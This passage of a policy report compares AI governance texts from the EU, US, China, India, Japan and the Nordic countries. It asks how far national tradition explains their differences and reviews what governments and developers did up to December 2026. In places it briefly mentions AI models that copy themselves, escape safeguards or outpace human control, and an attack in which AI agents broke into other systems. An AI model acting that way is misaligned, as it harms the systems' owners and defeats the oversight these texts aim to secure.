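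Lawmakers combined these ideas with product safety law. A toy or a lift sold in the EU needs a CE mark, which the maker can use only after showing that the product meets European requirements. The Act extends this to high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The method depends on knowing what a product is for, so it doesn't fit a frontier model that can do thousands of things. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models.

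The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition covers serious effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The law presumes that a model has this kind of risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave,
- assess and reduce the systemic risks,
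- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and
- protect the model against theft.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train would face the European duties but not the Californian ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales, or €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a company to take a model off the European market, which makes the EU's text the only one of the five main texts with a way to stop a release.

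An explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act lists the dangers lawmakers had in mind, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. Lawmakers thus included both present and future harms instead of choosing between them, but this left one regulator with a very wide range of risks to look for. They excluded AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes.

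Europeans have disagreed over all of this. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the 2019 expert group, complained that he had been asked to help draft red lines and that members close to industry then had them removed. The final guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. Five years later, the AI Act prohibited one of these, social scoring.

In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the most general models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany both wanted to protect their young AI companies. If the three governments had won, the European rules for these models would have looked much like the White House Accord. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the Act is a compromise between the two positions.

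### Japan

Japan's government has tried for ten years to get other countries to agree on principles without making them adopt the same laws. In 2016, when Japan hosted the G7's technology ministers, its minister Sanae Takaichi proposed shared principles for AI research, including "controllability". Takaichi became prime minister in 2025.

Japan chaired the G7 again in 2023 and started the Hiroshima process, which produced the eleven principles for developers of advanced AI. The governments added that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to carrying them out. This let the EU write a law and the United States rely on company promises, while both could say they were following the principles.

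The G7's accompanying code of conduct lists nearly the same dangers as the AI Act, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. So Japan and the EU agree fairly closely on what could go wrong, but they differ on what a government should do about a developer who ignores these dangers.

Japan passed an AI promotion law in May 2025. It created an AI headquarters under the prime minister, and companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but the law contains no fines. The dangers it mentions are crime, leaks of personal data and breach of copyright, which are much less severe than those in the G7's code. Existing laws still apply, so a company that leaks personal data can be penalized under privacy law.

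The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for cooperation among trusted partners for the sake of economic growth. Its signatories want an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation", and they connect AI to secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips. The statement sounds closer to the US government's position than to the European Union's.

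Japan's approach has the advantage that governments can join without rewriting their laws, and dozens outside the G7 have backed the process. But outsiders can't tell much about what a government will do from the fact that it has joined. A developer could follow the principles thoroughly in one country and barely at all in another without either government breaking its commitments.

Some people in Japan did not want to rely on cooperation. In February 2024 a team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law that would have required safety testing for the largest models and penalized developers who refused. Parliament passed a softer law a year later. Newspaper publishers also want more protection than the government has offered, and in August 2025 the Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers sued Perplexity, an American AI company, over its use of their articles.

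### The five beside the Nordic texts

Each of the main Nordic texts closely resembles one from abroad. Norway's 2020 strategy uses the EU experts' seven requirements. Langsikt's commandments are most like the New Delhi Declaration, since both are about sharing benefits and building national capacity.

The Finnish-Norwegian Call asks for human control and a role for the UN, as Xi does, and for testing before release, which is closer to the EU's approach. Like the companies that signed the White House Accord, it supports outside evaluation, but it asks for evaluators to have enough access "to assess risks", while the companies promise only an assessment of their controls.

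| Place | Main text | Danger it names | Who acts | Political idea | Disagreement at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House Accord (2026) | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack | Companies, voluntarily | Free enterprise and national strength | States with binding laws; Republicans who want more of them |
| China | Xi's Shanghai speech (2026) | Misuse, loss of control, exclusion of poorer countries | States, the UN and a new body in Shanghai | Sovereignty and development | Open models against security and revenue |
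| India | New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Exclusion from the benefits | Governments and industry, voluntarily | Welfare for all | Permission for new models; royalties for training data |
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Harm to health, safety, rights and society | Developers, under the Commission | Fundamental rights and product safety | Governments that preferred codes of conduct |
| Japan | Hiroshima principles (2023) and AI promotion law (2025) | Severe risks abroad; crime, data leaks and copyright at home | Companies, with each government choosing its method | Cooperation among trusted partners | Politicians who wanted penalties; newspaper publishers |
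| Finland and Norway | Call for Control (2026) | Models that escape safeguards and outpace control | Companies, governments and a possible institution | Human control and international law | Critics who want existing laws enforced first |
| Norway | Langsikt's Ten AI Commandments | Dependence on others and unequal gains | Mainly the Norwegian state | The Norwegian social model | Langsikt's own 2023 advice gave severe risk far more weight |
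| Norway | National AI strategy (2020) | Loss of trust and unfair decisions | Public agencies and companies | Trust and fundamental rights | The Board of Technology's later warning about superintelligence |

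## How much of the difference between principle sets does national tradition explain?

National tradition explains only a modest part of the difference between principle sets. Its influence is clearest in whom a country makes responsible for a danger and how it plans to share gains among its own people. Recent events, earlier international texts and the author's purpose better explain which dangers and safety measures a set includes.

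### A claim that can fail

National tradition doesn't explain a text if it could have explained a very different one equally well, and observers can easily find a tradition that fits once they have read the text. The text Norway signed appeals to the UN, which an observer can attribute to a small country's habit of relying on international law. If Norway had demanded national control of AI instead, the same observer could have cited its 1906 law to stop foreigners from taking over its waterfalls.

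To avoid this, the observer has to say beforehand which ideas count as traditional. For the Nordic countries, a fair list is universal welfare, organised labour relations, high public trust and an active state. If these shape AI principles, three things should follow:

- Texts from one tradition should resemble each other more than they resemble texts from elsewhere.
- Their distinctive ideas should appear in the country's older policy outside AI.
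- Those ideas should survive a change of government.

National tradition could still partly explain what a principle set contains even if the set resembles those from other countries, because ideas spread. Sweden gave the public a right to read official documents in 1766. National transparency rules have multiplied around the world in recent decades, according to nordics.info's *Open government in the Nordics*, so a Nordic text that includes transparency now resembles texts from elsewhere.

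Four other explanations compete with tradition:

| Explanation | Texts that should be alike | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| National tradition | Those from one country or region, whoever writes them | One country produces very different texts |
| Hosting frontier developers | American and Chinese ones, since both countries have companies to protect | The two countries choose different remedies |
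| Copying | Those written after the same international text | Authors add ideas that the model lacks |
| Kind of author | Those by ministers, by think tanks or by engineers, in any country | Ministers in different countries write very different texts |
| Recent events | Those published within a few months of each other | Texts from the same month name different dangers |

Most texts fit several rows. Cases are useful when the explanations make different predictions, for example when a country writes one text before it has an international model to copy and another afterwards.

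### What comparative studies have found

Portugal is such a case. In a chapter of *AI in the EU* (Larsson, 2020), the legal scholar Pedro Rubim Borges Fortes compared the government's 2017 report on digital skills with the AI strategy that grew out of it in 2019. The 2017 report raised no ethical concerns about research. Work on the AI strategy began in October 2018, six months after the European Commission decided to adopt an AI plan, and the finished strategy adopted the principles of the Commission's expert group. Portuguese tradition can hardly have changed in two years, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. But the strategy followed the EU guidelines only loosely, since it is vaguer about transparency and has little about law.

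Authors in many countries agree on broad values. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines and sorted their contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and trust in 28. No principle appeared in all 84, and authors who used the same word often disagreed about what it meant and who should act on it.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reached a similar result in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They compared 36 prominent documents and grouped 47 principles under eight themes. One theme, human control of technology, appeared in 69 percent of the documents, so the central demand of the Finnish-Norwegian Call was already common six years earlier. Newer documents also tended to cover all eight themes, as we would expect if their writers were reading each other's lists.

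The principles varied visibly with the kind of author. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices tended to favour audits, while companies more often suggested technical solutions. Public bodies put particular emphasis on jobs, and companies mentioned discrimination less than bias or fairness. The sample can't show whether Nordic authors differ from others in the same role, because it has only five Nordic documents, from a Finnish ministry, two Finnish companies, Norway's data protection authority and an Icelandic research institute.

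The most direct case for tradition is Stephen Cory Robinson's *Trust, Transparency, and Openness* (2020), which examined the Nordic countries' AI strategies for cultural values and concluded that trust, transparency and openness had shaped their discussion of AI. These values also exist outside AI policy. The OECD describes a strong culture of openness in Norwegian public decision-making, and Puranen and Brunkert (2026), in *Nordic Political Culture*, found the region exceptional in its support for personal freedom and liberal democracy.

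But Robinson had no comparison group from outside the region, so he couldn't show that the strategies were distinctive. Transparency wasn't distinctive, since seven in eight of the documents in the larger sample contained it. Trust is a better candidate because only a third of them contained it. It also recurs in Nordic work on public services, most recently in *The Nordic AI trust model*, a guide from Digg, Sweden's agency for digital government, that treats unexplained decisions as a threat to public confidence.

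Governments may also invoke their culture because it is useful to them. *Culture by design* (Hasselbalch, 2020) studied the EU's work on trustworthy AI in 2018 and 2019 and treated "cultural positioning" as an interest in its own right. Similarly, a speaker at a 2019 debate in Copenhagen, recounted in the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Data for common good*, contrasted Nordic aims with the money and thinking of Silicon Valley. A country that wants to sell trustworthy technology has a reason to praise its own trustworthiness, so a mention of trust is weak evidence that trust shaped the policy. A clause that requires the government to give something up, such as one that gives unions a seat in its decisions, would be much stronger evidence.

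The largest recent study is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched for national AI strategies in 205 states and analysed 74, along with regional strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They recorded which of a long list of goals, approaches and principles each strategy included. Support for research appeared in 71 national strategies and ethical use of AI in 68, but human rights appeared as a goal in only 23.

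The Nordic-Baltic group was the least aligned of the three, although it should have been among the most aligned if a shared tradition produced shared principles. Its national and regional texts both emphasized ethics and democracy, but they shared only five goals and ten approaches, and the regional strategy was more a declaration of values than a plan. African strategies followed their regional text most closely. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity of their own used it as a template.

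This is some evidence, but not decisive evidence, against the idea that national tradition explains the differences. Each national strategy was compared with the regional one, which is abstract and so offers few points to match. Three of the eight countries are also Baltic, and their history of welfare and labour relations is very different from that of the other five.

Governments also copy each other's descriptions of the problem. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) identifies three ideas that recur in texts agreed in bodies including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and NATO: AI opens a new era, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. The Finnish-Norwegian Call opens with the last of these. Støre's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency also had many precedents. Natorski cites a 2023 review that mapped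 47 proposals for international AI institutions, and the nuclear agency was one of the usual models.

Powerful states can shape the principles that other countries copy. An OECD government representative told Natorski that the chair had steered the 2019 negotiations towards a text the United States would accept. When Norway repeats an OECD principle, it may therefore be repeating a compromise made to secure US agreement. Nordic countries can also influence others, since Finland published one of the first three national AI strategies in 2017.

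### What counts of words and themes can miss

Themes that appear in most strategies reveal almost nothing about national tradition. Since 68 of the 74 strategies contain "ethical AI use", two picked at random would both contain it 84 percent of the time, so finding it in both Norway's and Denmark's is no evidence of a Nordic approach. A shared human rights goal would be stronger evidence, because two random strategies would both have one only 9 percent of the time.

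Broad categories can also hide the differences that tradition would produce. Jobin and colleagues put biased data and the distribution of AI's benefits under the same heading, "justice and fairness". A union document that calls for taxing AI profits and a company document that calls for cleaning up its training data would therefore count as sharing a principle, even though they would have nothing in common under narrower categories.

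Marking a subject as "present" also gives one sentence as much weight as a chapter. If a subject is marked "absent", the government may simply have covered it elsewhere. Only 15 strategies list national security as a goal, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may cover it in their defence plans instead. Similarly, a Nordic government may leave unions out of an AI strategy because labour agreements already give them a role.

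Trends in the counts can also mislead, because the 74 strategies include 18 from 2019 but only five from 2025. If half the 2019 strategies and all the 2025 ones mentioned safety testing, the count would fall from nine to five while the share doubled. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge the problem but use counts anyway, because percentages based on so few strategies would fluctuate widely.

Language limits both large samples. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies that weren't in English. RealKM (2019), a site on knowledge management, noted that the search by Jobin and colleagues may have favoured English documents and that the Beijing AI Principles appeared too late to include. American and British documents made up more than a third of the Jobin sample, and no African or South American country was represented by a document of its own. Countries that publish in English may be more likely to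 write for a foreign audience, which would make principles look more uniform worldwide than they are.

### Langsikt's commandments and the Finnish-Norwegian Call

These two texts come from the same tradition, and Norwegians worked on both. The ten demands that recur in texts on severe risk give a rough measure of how close they are. For each text, the overlap below is the number of these demands that appear in both it and the Call, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

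| Text | Shared with the Call | In either text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Hiroshima principles | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| Langsikt's 2023 advice to the government | 2 or 3 | 7 | 29–43% |
| Red lines call | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| Langsikt's Ten AI Commandments | 1 at most | 7 | 14% |

The Call's only possible match with the commandments is on human control, if support for human judgement counts as human control. The Call is much closer to promises made by mostly American companies than to a list from Oslo.

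The measure is partly unfair to the commandments because it covers only demands about severe risk, so a list about sharing gains would score low whoever wrote it. But the same tradition produced one text about gains and another about danger, and that difference still needs explaining. Langsikt wrote both the commandments and its very different 2023 advice within about three years, so national tradition can't account for the difference between them. Langsikt's wish for cross-party agreement on the commandments probably explains it. The Bletchley summit may also have contributed, since the 2023 advice dates from the same month.

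The ten-point form isn't much evidence of national tradition either. Langsikt borrowed it from Norway's oil policy, but Spiekermann-Hoff, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of 10*, took it from the Bible. Their group of mostly Austrian and German academics wrote "Ten Rules for the Digital World" for individuals to follow, such as not attributing humanity to machines and making room for time offline, while Langsikt's points are mostly tasks for the state.

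### Two Nordic national strategies

Finland's October 2017 strategy aimed to make AI and robotics "the cornerstones of success for Finnish companies", according to *Annex 2*, a survey by the Nordic research funding body NordForsk. Norway's January 2020 strategy adopted the seven requirements of the EU's expert group and made trust central.

Publication dates explain much of this difference. Finland's first strategy came out in 2017, before the European Commission had an AI plan, so it can't have been a response to an EU recommendation, although the companion page, NordForsk's *National AI strategies 2017-2023*, presents the Nordic strategies that way. Norway wrote its strategy after the EU guidelines appeared, so its approach to ethics has more in common with Portugal's 2019 strategy than with Finland's.

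The Norwegian strategy lists "tripartite cooperation between employers, unions and government" among the country's strengths because it makes restructuring easier, and this idea does look traditional. The EU's seven requirements contain nothing like it. The idea is much older than AI policy, as the 1975 agreement on computers at work shows. It also survived a change of government. A Conservative-led cabinet published the strategy, and Støre, a Labour prime minister, made nearly the same argument in 2024.

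Finland's 2018 report on work in the age of AI partly matches Norway's position. Concern about jobs is common among public bodies everywhere, so the report alone would be weak evidence of Nordic tradition. Norway's confidence that unions will help with the change is less common and is the clearest sign of that tradition in either country's official texts.

### Signatories with little in common

The foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that doesn't allow trade unions, signed the same Call as the prime minister of Norway. The two countries' traditions can't explain this agreement, unless the text is general enough to suit almost any tradition. Signing the Call is also weaker evidence than writing it, because most of the leaders only had to find it acceptable.

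Neither the United States nor China signed, but this is weak evidence that countries with frontier developers resist outside control. If 20 of the UN's 193 members had signed at random, both countries would have been missing about 80 percent of the time. Trump's explicit rejection of global control is better evidence, though China has no similar objection to a UN role.

Four of the five Nordic countries signed, compared with 16 of the other 188 UN members. The gap is large, but it may reflect personal ties more than shared ideas, since Stubb and Støre gathered support by phone. Sweden, which has the same tradition as its neighbours, didn't sign.

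Alliances at the UN also bring together very different political systems. Natorski describes two groups of countries that formed around AI resolutions there, one of about 70 led by the United States and Morocco and one of about 80 led by China and Zambia. He sees richer and poorer countries tending to divide between them, which has more to do with wealth and alliances than with a common political culture.

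### Sharing gains and preventing disasters

Tradition may matter more in clauses on sharing gains, since welfare systems differ between countries but a dangerous model is equally dangerous everywhere. The Nordic texts partly support this. Langsikt's call to adapt taxes and ownership, Norway's trust in unions and the Swedish proposals for labour-market policy all have roots in older Nordic policy. They are also unusual, as only six of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied mentioned solidarity, mostly in connection with jobs and social safety nets.

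But this applies only to sharing within a country. Most governments want the gains from AI. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 61 aim to build national capacity and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. Sharing between countries is central to the New Delhi Declaration and to Xi's speech in Shanghai, so it isn't distinctively Nordic either.

The principle sets describe similar severe risks, but their remedies often come from older national traditions: product safety law in the EU, company auditing in the United States and state authority in China. The United States and China both host frontier developers, so hosting alone can't explain why the United States relies on companies and China on the state.

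Other researchers have also linked countries' AI policies to their national traditions. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cites a study by Hälterlein that links Germany's "human-centred" AI policy to ordoliberalism, a German school of thought in which the state sets firm rules for markets and lets companies compete within them. It also cites Hine and Floridi, who relate American and Chinese AI policy to each country's values and institutions.

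The weeks after the Hugging Face attack came close to a natural experiment. The Finnish-Norwegian Call and the White House Accord appeared eight days apart, and both addressed AI systems that break into other systems. The attack explains why they address the same danger, but not why their remedies differ. The American companies agreed to hire auditors, while the Nordic leaders asked for an international institution. National tradition is a plausible reason for that difference, but so is the small Nordic countries' lack of power over the companies.

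Changes of government limit how much national tradition can explain, even for remedies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Both presidents came from the same national tradition, as did the California lawmakers who passed a binding law later that year. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) repeats a warning that rigid categories can obscure how mixed many national approaches are. Tradition seems to provide a range of familiar policy tools, from which the politicians in power choose.

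The Nordic demand for control of frontier models hasn't faced this test yet. Finland is due to elect a new parliament in April 2027.

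## What have governments and developers done after the principles were published?

By early December 2026, Norway was consulting experts on how to follow up the Finnish-Norwegian Call, but the Call had not led to a new law or an international institution. Many AI developers have published the safety policies they promised at Seoul in 2024. Researchers graded twelve of these policies and gave none more than 35 percent.

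### Norway's new strategy

On 5 October, two weeks after the Call, the Norwegian government announced that it would write a new national AI strategy (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*). The new strategy is due in the first half of 2027 and will replace the one from January 2020, which came out nearly three years before ChatGPT.

On 12 October, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the Norwegian government had recently met specialists and organisations to hear their views. Officials will use these views partly to follow up the Call. This is the clearest link so far between the Call and domestic policy.

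The government then collected 216 written submissions for its new AI strategy. *216 innspill til ny KI-strategi* (Rognsvåg, 2026) highlights sovereignty, responsible use and the technological race as themes, along with a demand that employers introduce AI together with their staff. These are closer to the concerns in Langsikt's commandments than to those in the Call. If ministers follow the submissions, severe risk could be a small part of the strategy.

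A separate committee is looking at the worst dangers. Its eight members work under Olav Lysne, a professor at OsloMet university (Teige, 2026, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*). They first met on 13 November and must report by 1 March 2027. They will consider extreme scenarios, from biological weapons to AI that is completely out of control (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Skal forberede Norge på KI-trusler*). The government will use their advice in the AI strategy and when it revises its national security strategy.

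The next steps might take years, judging by Lysne's earlier work. In 2016 a committee he led recommended letting the intelligence service collect data that crosses Norway's borders, under strict conditions. The Storting passed a law allowing this in 2020.

Norway might well have done most of this without the Call. A week before the launch, Haraldsen (2026), in *Norge trenger en ny KI-strategi*, had already told the new digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, to make a new strategy his first task. He gave reasons unrelated to catastrophe: public agencies were using more AI but nobody could trace the gains, and trust in the technology was falling, especially among young people. In June the research minister, Sigrun Aasland, called AI "a matter of security policy" in a speech the government published, and announced a task force on Norway's digital dependence.

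Norway's security authority, NSM, has also raised its assessment of the national cyber risk to "high". Trollheimsporten's *NSM hever det nasjonale cyberrisikonivået til høyt* quotes NSM's director as saying that successful cyber operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled in six months. He named AI as one reason for the higher risk, although nobody had yet documented an attack in Norway that used AI agents. The cyber risk alone would be a good reason to appoint a committee on AI and security, so the Call probably did more to put loss of control on the agenda than to start the work.

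The Norwegian government has proposed a modest 45.1 million kroner for KI Norge (AI Norway) in 2027. KI Norge advises companies and public agencies and helps to run the national AI sandbox, according to Head Topics' *KI Norge lanseres*. Ruud (2026) complained in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* that he could read what the money was for, but found it harder to see what it would improve in Norway.

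Under the November agreement with the UK, KI Norge is the intended partner of the British AI Security Institute, according to the Cabinet Office. The British institute tests frontier models and had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025, roughly twenty times KI Norge's proposed budget. Norway can learn a lot from it, but KI Norge would need different staff and more money to do the same work.

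### Whether the government has taken up Langsikt's proposals

There is no sign that any official text has adopted the Ten AI Commandments. In her June speech, Aasland said she wanted Norway to develop research, build infrastructure and cooperate with like-minded countries, all of which are also in the commandments. But she didn't mention Langsikt, and the government was already funding all three.

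Some of Langsikt's older ideas look more like what the government later did. In October 2023, its staff suggested ten measures to a new minister in *Ti tiltak til den nye KI-ministeren* (Digi.no). One was to make the Digitalisation Directorate an AI hub for the public sector, and KI Norge is now part of that directorate. The inquiry into AI and security that the staff later requested resembles the Lysne committee's task.

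Neither resemblance shows that Langsikt changed the government's mind. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox and name enforcement authorities, and Norway plans to adopt the same rules, so it needed something like KI Norge anyway.

Norway has not yet adopted the proposal that matters most for the Call, Langsikt's register of AI accidents. Støre has asked all governments to share incident reports with each other, and Norway can hardly do that unless someone in the country collects them.

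### Finland, Denmark and Sweden

Finland began its own review about two weeks before the Call was launched, so the Call can't have caused it. In early September, its foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, announced a group of Finnish and foreign experts to study what AI means for foreign and security policy, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. She argued that public debate had focused more on the economy and everyday work than on the balance of power between states. The group was to cover technological dependence, security threats and Europe's ability to make its own technology decisions, and to make recommendations by the end of November. The review and the Call probably came from the same worry in Helsinki.

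Denmark signed the Call, but its main AI plan dates from December 2024. It has moved faster on the EU's AI Act, which is legally binding. In May 2025 its parliament passed a law naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, about three months before the EU's deadline.

Sweden didn't sign the Call. Its government had published a new strategy in February 2026, a year after the AI Commission's final roadmap. Ministers want Sweden to become one of the world's top ten AI nations by being very good at using AI rather than by competing to build the underlying models. In the foreword to Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges AI-strategi* (2026), they promise to work hard to keep Swedish companies at the forefront.

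Unlike the Call, the Swedish strategy has a mechanism for following it through. The government will review progress every year and carry out the plan through budgets and instructions to its agencies, according to Realtid's *AI-strategin pressas av näringslivet*. Critics thought even this was too weak. Two agencies have the task of "supporting" the strategy, and Per Clingweld of AI Sweden, a national centre for applied AI, compared supporting it rather than driving it to having a gym card rather than exercising. His colleague Mikael Ljungblom called for bold leadership and much more investment in a statement from AI Sweden (2026). They complain that Sweden will adopt AI too slowly, so better follow-up of this strategy wouldn't necessarily make frontier models safer.

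### The UN, the G7 and the G20

The UN's scientific panel released its brief on loss of human control on the day Stubb and Støre launched the Call. The panel had almost certainly begun writing it before the two leaders' dinner in Lapland a week earlier, so the two texts had a common cause rather than one prompting the other. The General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025 and limited it to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons, one of Stubb's main worries.

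The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue is the obvious place to discuss the institution that the Call describes, but its delegates have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. In November the Secretary-General asked for a global framework within a year. To meet that deadline, governments would have to start negotiating somewhere else very soon.

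The G7, where Støre had placed some of his hopes, looks less promising than it did in September. The chair passes from France to the United States in 2027, and President Trump has rejected global control of AI. The G20 chair passes from the United States to the UK that year, and the British prime minister wants to negotiate an AI agreement. Britain will therefore have the best opportunity to negotiate one in 2027, if the American government is willing to take part.

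In late September, Axios reported that the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, had also agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. They have so far agreed only to talk, but if they produce rules, those could matter more than anything the 20 countries behind the Call agree on without them.

Some of the most relevant work since September has come from governments that did not sign. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers "do not release the system" if they can't adequately control the risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The leaders behind the Call had not asked for this. The British government is also considering changes to a cybersecurity bill and ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses.

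In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no duty on developers. She added that the reporting rules might apply only to the victims, such as hospitals and utilities. This would be a serious weakness, because a hospital can report that its computers were broken into but may not know that an AI agent did it, or whose agent it was.

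In Washington, a presidential task force met on 12 November and discussed progress on national standards for how developers should report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. So within two months, two governments that had not joined the Call were working on one of its main demands. The Hugging Face attack and the similar cases that followed are a better explanation for this than the Call.

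### The red lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an international agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026. In early December there was none, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. Even the Secretary-General's timetable runs about ten months past it. The November talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons were the closest governments had come to negotiating one of the campaign's sample red lines, and they ended with an agreement to continue talking.

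A treaty can be agreed in fifteen months, though that is fast. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 countries did. Axworthy had a single weapon to ban, a government willing to host the talks, and a draft text that Austria had written. The red lines campaigners had a deadline but no host or draft, and they had deliberately left the list of prohibitions open.

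The landmine treaty is only partly encouraging. It reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, because dozens of other countries had been laying or selling mines. Few countries have frontier AI developers, so a red lines treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain.

### How well developers have kept their promises

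Three sets of promises now have enough of a record for outsiders to examine:

| Promise | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies | Researchers score what each company has made public | Average just over 50%, highest 83% |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 12 published safety frameworks | Researchers grade each framework against 65 criteria | 8% to 35% |
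| Hiroshima reporting (2025) | 20 organisations | Organisations answer a questionnaire | No scores |

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight promises to President Biden on subjects such as outside testing, cybersecurity and research into risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

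The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. But the researchers could credit only what a company had disclosed. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would get the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected, and companies have sensible reasons to keep security details private. The low average is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping this promise, but weaker evidence that companies are breaking it.

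The companies that made voluntary commitments at Seoul had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Only three had anything like one before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit ended. That timing is hard to explain without the Seoul deadline, so this is one of the few cases where a voluntary text clearly caused companies to act.

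The published frameworks were often thin. xAI's was a draft, and the company missed its own deadline for finishing it by about three months. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the 12 frameworks available by then, although 20 companies had signed. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible for doing so. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would score only 52 percent. Most companies had not quantified how much risk they would accept or stated clearly which abilities would make them stop development.

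These grades assess written frameworks, and a company might ignore an excellent one or be careful in practice despite a vague one. The grades also can't be compared with the White House scores, which measured companies against their own promises, because the grades were based on what would be expected of a nuclear operator or an airline.

The Hiroshima process produced the mildest check on developers. The OECD opened its reporting framework in February 2025, and 20 organisations answered its questions in the first round, including several large American developers and many Japanese companies. The OECD publishes the answers without grading them. A customer can compare how two developers describe their testing but cannot tell from the answers whether the descriptions are accurate.

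### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It removed that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, though its chief executive now wants the whole industry to slow down.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while competitors carried on with weaker safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

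The argument is coherent, and it fits what Amodei wrote seven months later about slowing down together. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as those reasons were growing stronger. The new policy also lets Anthropic judge the size of its own lead.

Although Anthropic dropped the pledge, it still held back the full release of a new model because it considered the model too dangerous for the public, as Tech.eu noted in October. That decision concerned only release, while the old pledge had also covered training.

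### What turns a principle into conduct

Law is the most reliable way to keep a company from dropping its commitments, because a company can't exempt itself from a law by publishing a new policy. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but it still has to obey the AI Act, which the code was meant to help companies follow.

California's act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them revise a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge, provided it explained why.

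Governments can also put principles into contracts. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and to write the principles into their contracts. Neither principle concerns severe risk, but the order shows how quickly a large customer can attach conditions. Norway could require independent evaluation before a ministry buys a frontier model, but a developer might refuse because Norway is a small market. The 20 countries behind the Call would have more influence if they agreed on the same clause, though there is no sign that they have discussed one.

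Auditing has not yet had a fair test. The companies that signed the White House Accord have until the end of the year to hire their auditors. The closest thing to an audit so far is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI limited what the two groups could examine.

A named body seems to help most when it has a deadline and a specific task. Norway's Lysne committee has both and should report in March, but nobody has been assigned to explore the international institution in the Call. Changing what developers do takes more than a deadline and a task. Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled staff, and ITPro reported that it again has access to major American models before release, but it depends on the developers' consent and can't block a launch.

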